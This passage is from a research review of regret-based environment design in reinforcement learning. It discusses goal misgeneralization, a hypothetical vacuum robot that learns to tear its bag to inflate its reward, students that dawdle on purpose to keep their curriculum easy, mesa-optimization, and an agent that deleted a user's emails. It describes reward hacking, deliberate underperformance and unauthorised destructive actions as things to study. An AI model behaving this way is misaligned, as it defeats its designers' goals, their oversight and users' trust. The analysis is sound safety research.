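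Sometimes the training reward is consistent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had always appeared together in training, so pursuing either would have earned the same reward. A regret-seeking generator could resolve this ambiguity only if the simulator could produce both objects and the designer had decided which one to reward.

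They also proposed a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing any goal. It compares the probability of a recorded path under a mixture of goal-seeking agents, each with a different goal, with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, the test assigned a probability above 99.9% to goal-seeking for a policy that navigated reliably to the wrong square, and about 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation becomes intractable in larger environments, and it requires specifying in advance how likely each possible goal is.

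Success on distinguishing levels is also limited evidence. A mouse that finds the cheese wherever it lies isn't giving up cheese for the corner, but it might still value the corner a little. The discount in these experiments was 0.999 per step, so a detour of 20 steps reduces the return by less than 2%. A mouse that visited the corner first whenever it was no more than 20 steps out of the way would satisfy Theorem 2 with ε = 0.02. The theorem limits how much return the student can lose by pursuing a proxy goal, but it doesn't show that the student has no such goal.

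### Goals that form in stages

No independent group appears to have repeated the 2025 experiments. The closest follow-up is *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original study. They trained an agent in a similar grid world, placing the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a uniformly random position in the rest.

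The agent learned in three stages. It first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. So it adopted something like the proxy goal for a while, even though most of its levels were distinguishing. Between stages, regret dropped sharply and a measure of the policy's complexity rose. Elliott and colleagues derive this pattern from a mathematical model in which learning trades off simplicity against performance, and simple policies with high regret come before complex ones with low regret.

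This may explain the pattern behind Theorem 1. If the corner-seeking policy is simpler, learning will tend to find it first, and when distinguishing levels are rare, replacing it gains almost nothing. A curriculum that selects for regret would increase that gain. Elliott and colleagues used a fixed distribution of levels, so they didn't test this.

A goal learned early may also continue to affect an agent's behaviour after it has learned a better one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze and then, in most cases, trained them further to reach another. They tested 108 such agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and defined an agent's preference as the object it reached first more often. The preferences were fairly consistent, since a single score per object predicted the more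 frequent choice in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores.

The agents kept their preferences for the first object's features through the second stage, even when the second object didn't share them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new features. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the yellow gem, so a feature's salience probably depends on the network and the images.

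Brown and Young changed which object earned the reward, whereas the mouse was rewarded for cheese throughout. Their result therefore only raises the possibility that, in environment design, a student could keep some preference for the corner after a curator has found the mazes that penalize it. The returns in the 2025 experiments would show such a preference only if it made the student collect noticeably less cheese.

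## What can an adaptive environment do to an agent's goals that regret does not correct?

In the cheese experiments, choosing levels by regret could correct a proxy goal because the program computed the reward correctly on every level. If the reward itself contains an error, a regret-seeking generator may make the problem worse. Other concerns remain even with a correct reward. A student's performance affects which levels it gets next, varied levels may favour networks that plan towards objectives of their own, and a designer can't foresee everything a student will learn from a changing environment. Researchers have measured parts of these problems in other settings, but the case that they arise in adaptive environments rests mostly on argument.

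### When the reward is wrong

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for collecting dirt. It might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly.

To see how a generator would respond to this error, suppose the designer wants the dirt off the floor at the end, but the robot earns a reward of 1 for each scoop it picks up. Every room contains 5 scoops of dirt, and some rooms also have an exposed nail. A robot that tears its bag on the nail can pick up 20 scoops in the time available, because it keeps spilling and collecting the same dirt. The student robot has not found this trick and picks up 4 scoops in either kind of room.

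| Room | Best achievable return | Student's return | Regret under the written reward | Regret under the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| With a nail | 20 | 4 | 16 | 1 |

The two rooms are equally useful to the designer because the student leaves one scoop behind in each. But the scoring error raises the best achievable return in the room with the nail, so the generator receives a reward of 16 for building that room and only 1 for the other. Training then reduces the regret by teaching the student to tear its bag.

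Even a robot that picked up all 5 scoops in every room would have a regret of 15 in rooms with a nail, while one that also tore its bag whenever it could would have a regret of 0 everywhere. Training for minimax regret therefore favours the robot that tears its bag. Under domain randomization, if one room in 1,000 had a nail, the robot that only cleans would lose just 0.015 per room on average, or about 0.3% of the best return, so training might never teach it to tear its bag. Here the rarity of the revealing levels protects the behaviour that the designer wants, whereas it let the corner-seeking mouse keep its proxy goal.

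*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a written reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. The paper proves that this condition almost never holds when the agent can choose any policy, including random ones. A written reward that ranks policies differently from the true reward is then unhackable only if one of the two gives every policy the same expected return. Otherwise, some change of policy raises the written return and lowers the true one, but the theorem does not show that training will find it.

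The usual regret estimates would delay the problem. Maximum Monte Carlo uses the student's own best return on a level, so the estimate for a room with a nail doesn't stand out until the student tears its bag by accident. If one such accident brings in 12 scoops, the estimated regret jumps to about 8, and the curator replays the room until the student can tear the bag reliably. ACCEL would also make copies of the room. In PAIRED, the antagonist could discover the trick first, which would raise the generator's reward.

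A reward that correctly identifies success can still lead a generator to build unhelpful levels if it includes no bonus for speed. According to *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2022), when tasks are built from many elements, a generator without that bonus adds as many as it can, and the resulting levels could slow learning more than random levels would.

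There is plenty of evidence that agents exploit faulty rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) predicted that this would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes, including one about an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game to appear successful. Anecdotes can't show how often this happens, and no experiment appears to have combined a regret-seeking generator with a reward known to be wrong. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) comes closest to stating the concern for language models, arguing that a model that exploits an imperfect checker also corrupts any curriculum based on its results.

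A designer might use the generator's behaviour to find errors in the reward. If the level buffer fills up with rooms containing nails, someone who inspects the highest-scoring rooms may notice the error and correct it before the robot enters a real house. A person has to do this because the training loop can't distinguish an exploit from a useful skill.

Another response is to trust the written reward less. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers write a reward with particular scenarios in mind, so an agent should be cautious about following it in new ones. In the paper's experiments, this helped reduce the side effects of a wrong reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* similarly suggests that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain on rare distinguishing levels.

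Inverse reward design would be difficult to combine with environment design. If the reward in a room is uncertain, the regret is uncertain too. The method also relies on knowing which training scenarios the designer had in mind, but a generator produces scenarios the designer may never have considered.

### Could a student keep its own levels easy?

A student might collect more reward over a training run by doing badly on purpose. For example, under the maze reward used in the PAIRED experiments, a goal 10 steps away allows a return of 0.964 and a goal 100 steps away allows 0.64. Suppose the student can solve the short maze perfectly but averages 0.3 on the long one, and the generator knows the exact regret.

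| Student's behaviour | Return on short maze | Regret on short maze | Regret on long maze | Maze the generator builds | Return collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does its best | 0.964 | 0 | 0.34 | long | 0.3 |
| Dawdles on the short maze | 0.6 | 0.364 | 0.34 | short | 0.6 |

The student would keep the generator building short mazes, and double its own return, by taking about 111 steps to reach a goal 10 steps away. This works even though the regret is exact, but it depends on the short maze having a higher best possible return. If the best possible return were 1 in every maze, doing worse could only increase the student's largest regret, and so lower its return on the level the generator chose.

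Ordinary training discourages this strategy because dawdling lowers the return of the current episode. The benefit comes in later episodes, when the generator builds another short maze, and the current episode's return doesn't include that benefit.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this kind of situation in general. Auto-induced distributional shift means that a learner's own behaviour changes the inputs it receives later. A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift if doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it, even with enough capacity and training. The paper shows that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

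Their main example is population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Periodically, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then slightly changes every learner's settings, such as its learning rate. The selection step compares results without regard to how the learners achieved them. Suppose each student in environment design had its own curriculum, and the selection step compared returns on those curricula. A student that happened to dawdle could get easier mazes and therefore score higher. The selection step would then copy its weights, and the copies would dawdle too.

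Krueger and colleagues tested the effect in a game where an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount γ to 0 so that the agent would learn only from the immediate reward and should defect.

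With the basic learning algorithm, agents almost always learned to defect. With population-based training added, they often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent selection. A second test, in which poor predictions made later prediction tasks easier, gave a similar result. In a simulated news service, population-based training made a recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests faster and further.

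Even without selection, considering only immediate reward did not always prevent cooperation. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. The algorithm therefore credited the current action with a benefit of the previous one.

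None of these tests used a curriculum of levels, so they apply to environment design only by analogy. The conditions are plausible, though, since DeepMind's XLand system combined automatic task selection with population-based training. Whether such a system rewards dawdling depends on how it compares its agents.

Comparing all the students on the same fixed set of levels would remove most of the advantage. A student that had kept its training levels easy would gain nothing in the comparison and would probably do worse because it had practised less. Krueger and colleagues tried another remedy, context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that the benefit of an action goes to a different learner. In the game, this reduced cooperation to near the level seen without selection, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of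 the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

A student can also distort its curriculum without any incentive to do so. *False Frontiers* (2026) describes "co-cheating" in language models that generate their own search tasks. The solver trains on answers that may be wrong, and its results guide which new tasks are generated. The paper proposes a remedy based on cross-fitting, a statistical technique that keeps a model from evaluating data it was trained on. The technique's statistical guarantees don't apply here because an adaptive curriculum does not supply independent samples.

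### Do varied levels favour agents that plan?

So far, "goal" has mostly described behaviour. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider a stronger sense, in which the network itself contains a goal. They call a network a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training selects the network for its return, but the internal objective might differ from that return, so in a new situation the network could plan competently for the wrong objective.

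Their argument that variety favours such networks uses a simple model. Suppose there are *N* kinds of level and each needs a completely different policy. Training can supply *P* bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining policies. It can spend all of this on ready-made rules, divided among the *N* kinds, or spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search procedure that supplies *x* bits on whatever level the agent meets. Each kind of level then gets

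(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits in total. If *P* is 1,000 and a search procedure worth 10 bits costs 400 to build, ready-made rules are better for 10 kinds of level, giving 100 bits each against 60 + 10 = 70. For 100 kinds, search is better, giving 6 + 10 = 16 bits against 10. The balance tips at 40 kinds. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and they admit that *N* is hard to define.

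Some of the argument applies to adaptive curricula. A curator that selects for regret keeps finding levels where the student's current rules fail. In a small experiment on grids with lava, ACCEL started from empty rooms and soon produced levels with more lava than the other methods. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* attributes this entirely to the pursuit of high regret. Many of the students in maze experiments also have memory, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to make learned search easier.

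But a curriculum can add levels without adding kinds of level in the model's sense. Students trained with Robust PLR and ACCEL learned roughly to follow a wall, one simple rule that works in a huge number of mazes. A regret-seeking curator can also narrow the training distribution, as one did when it replayed almost only T-mazes. An adaptive curriculum could therefore make learned search either more or less useful than random levels would.

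Hubinger and colleagues also argue that complex environments favour internal objectives that are only proxies. Working out which actions eventually lead to reward takes computation, and a network can avoid this by pursuing something that usually accompanies reward. When the reward is correct, regret can counter such a proxy if pursuing it loses reward on some level. In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp, and the agent earns a reward when the lamp is lit. An agent that values button presses then behaves the same as one that values light. A generator could distinguish them by building a level with a broken button, but if the simulator can't produce such a level, both agents have the same regret on every level.

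There is good evidence that ordinary training can produce planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without a built-in planning algorithm. The researchers found that the network represented future moves, and that altering these representations changed the agent's behaviour accordingly, so the plans helped determine its actions. The agent's planning resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at the same time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) discusses learned planning in the same type of network and links it to the risk of mesa-optimization.

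Planning alone does not show that an agent has an objective that differs from the reward. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. No study appears to have tested whether adaptive curricula make learned search more common. One test would be to train one copy of the same Sokoban network on random levels and another on levels chosen by regret, then look for plans in both.

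### Levels that nobody foresaw

A designer can inspect a fixed set of levels before the agent trains on them. In an open-ended system, the designer sets the rules for producing levels and finds out later what those rules lead to. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this role to regulating an economy.

They distinguish three things that can differ: the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives in the algorithm, and the incentives the resulting agents acquire. In POET, for example, the ideal might be a walker that copes with any terrain. The explicit incentives are a band of acceptable scores and a preference for novel courses, and these incentives produced specialists that often failed on one another's courses.

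Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction but produced humans with many other desires. Hubinger and colleagues use the same example to illustrate misalignment. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, comes from having moved beyond evolution's incentives. If so, a designer may not always want an agent's goals to match the explicit incentives, which makes safe control harder to define.

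The paper makes few confident recommendations and proposes experiments instead. One is to stop an open-ended run partway, continue it several times with different random seeds, and measure how far the results diverge. Another is to search for as many new behaviours as possible without trying any that crash into a wall. A third is to change the physical constants in POET's simulator and test whether its solutions still work, as a cheap substitute for moving a robot into the real world.

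In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that unpredictability is built into open-ended systems. They define such a system partly by novelty, meaning that if an observer stops learning at some point, the system will always go on to produce outputs that the observer finds harder to predict than earlier ones. A safety test therefore can't certify what the system will produce afterwards.

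This conclusion follows largely from the definition, which doesn't fit most environment design very well. The original POET stopped producing new kinds of course after about 20,000 rounds. Most students also have a fixed reward, which Sheth and colleagues accept as a basis for prediction. An obstacle course can also be hard to predict and still be harmless. Sheth and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents built on language models. Their examples include an agent that deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first, but that case doesn't involve an adaptive curriculum.

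In the game with apples and bananas, the student's best choice kept changing as the curator switched between levels, so a test at one moment could have been misleading about the student's behavior a little later.

The strongest reply is that a generator can expose failures before deployment. The cheese experiments support this, since regret-based curators picked out rare levels that ordinary training largely missed. Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can improve robustness, but argue that they can also produce failures under untested conditions. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) supports open-ended learning and grants part of this concern. It says that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness together, and treats solving the safety problems as a minimum specification for any system worth building.

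A designer can avoid the problem of a changing student by freezing its weights after training and letting the generator keep searching for levels where it fails. Any failure found this way belongs to the agent that will be deployed. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, because the search covers only levels that the simulator allows and detects only failures that lower the written reward.
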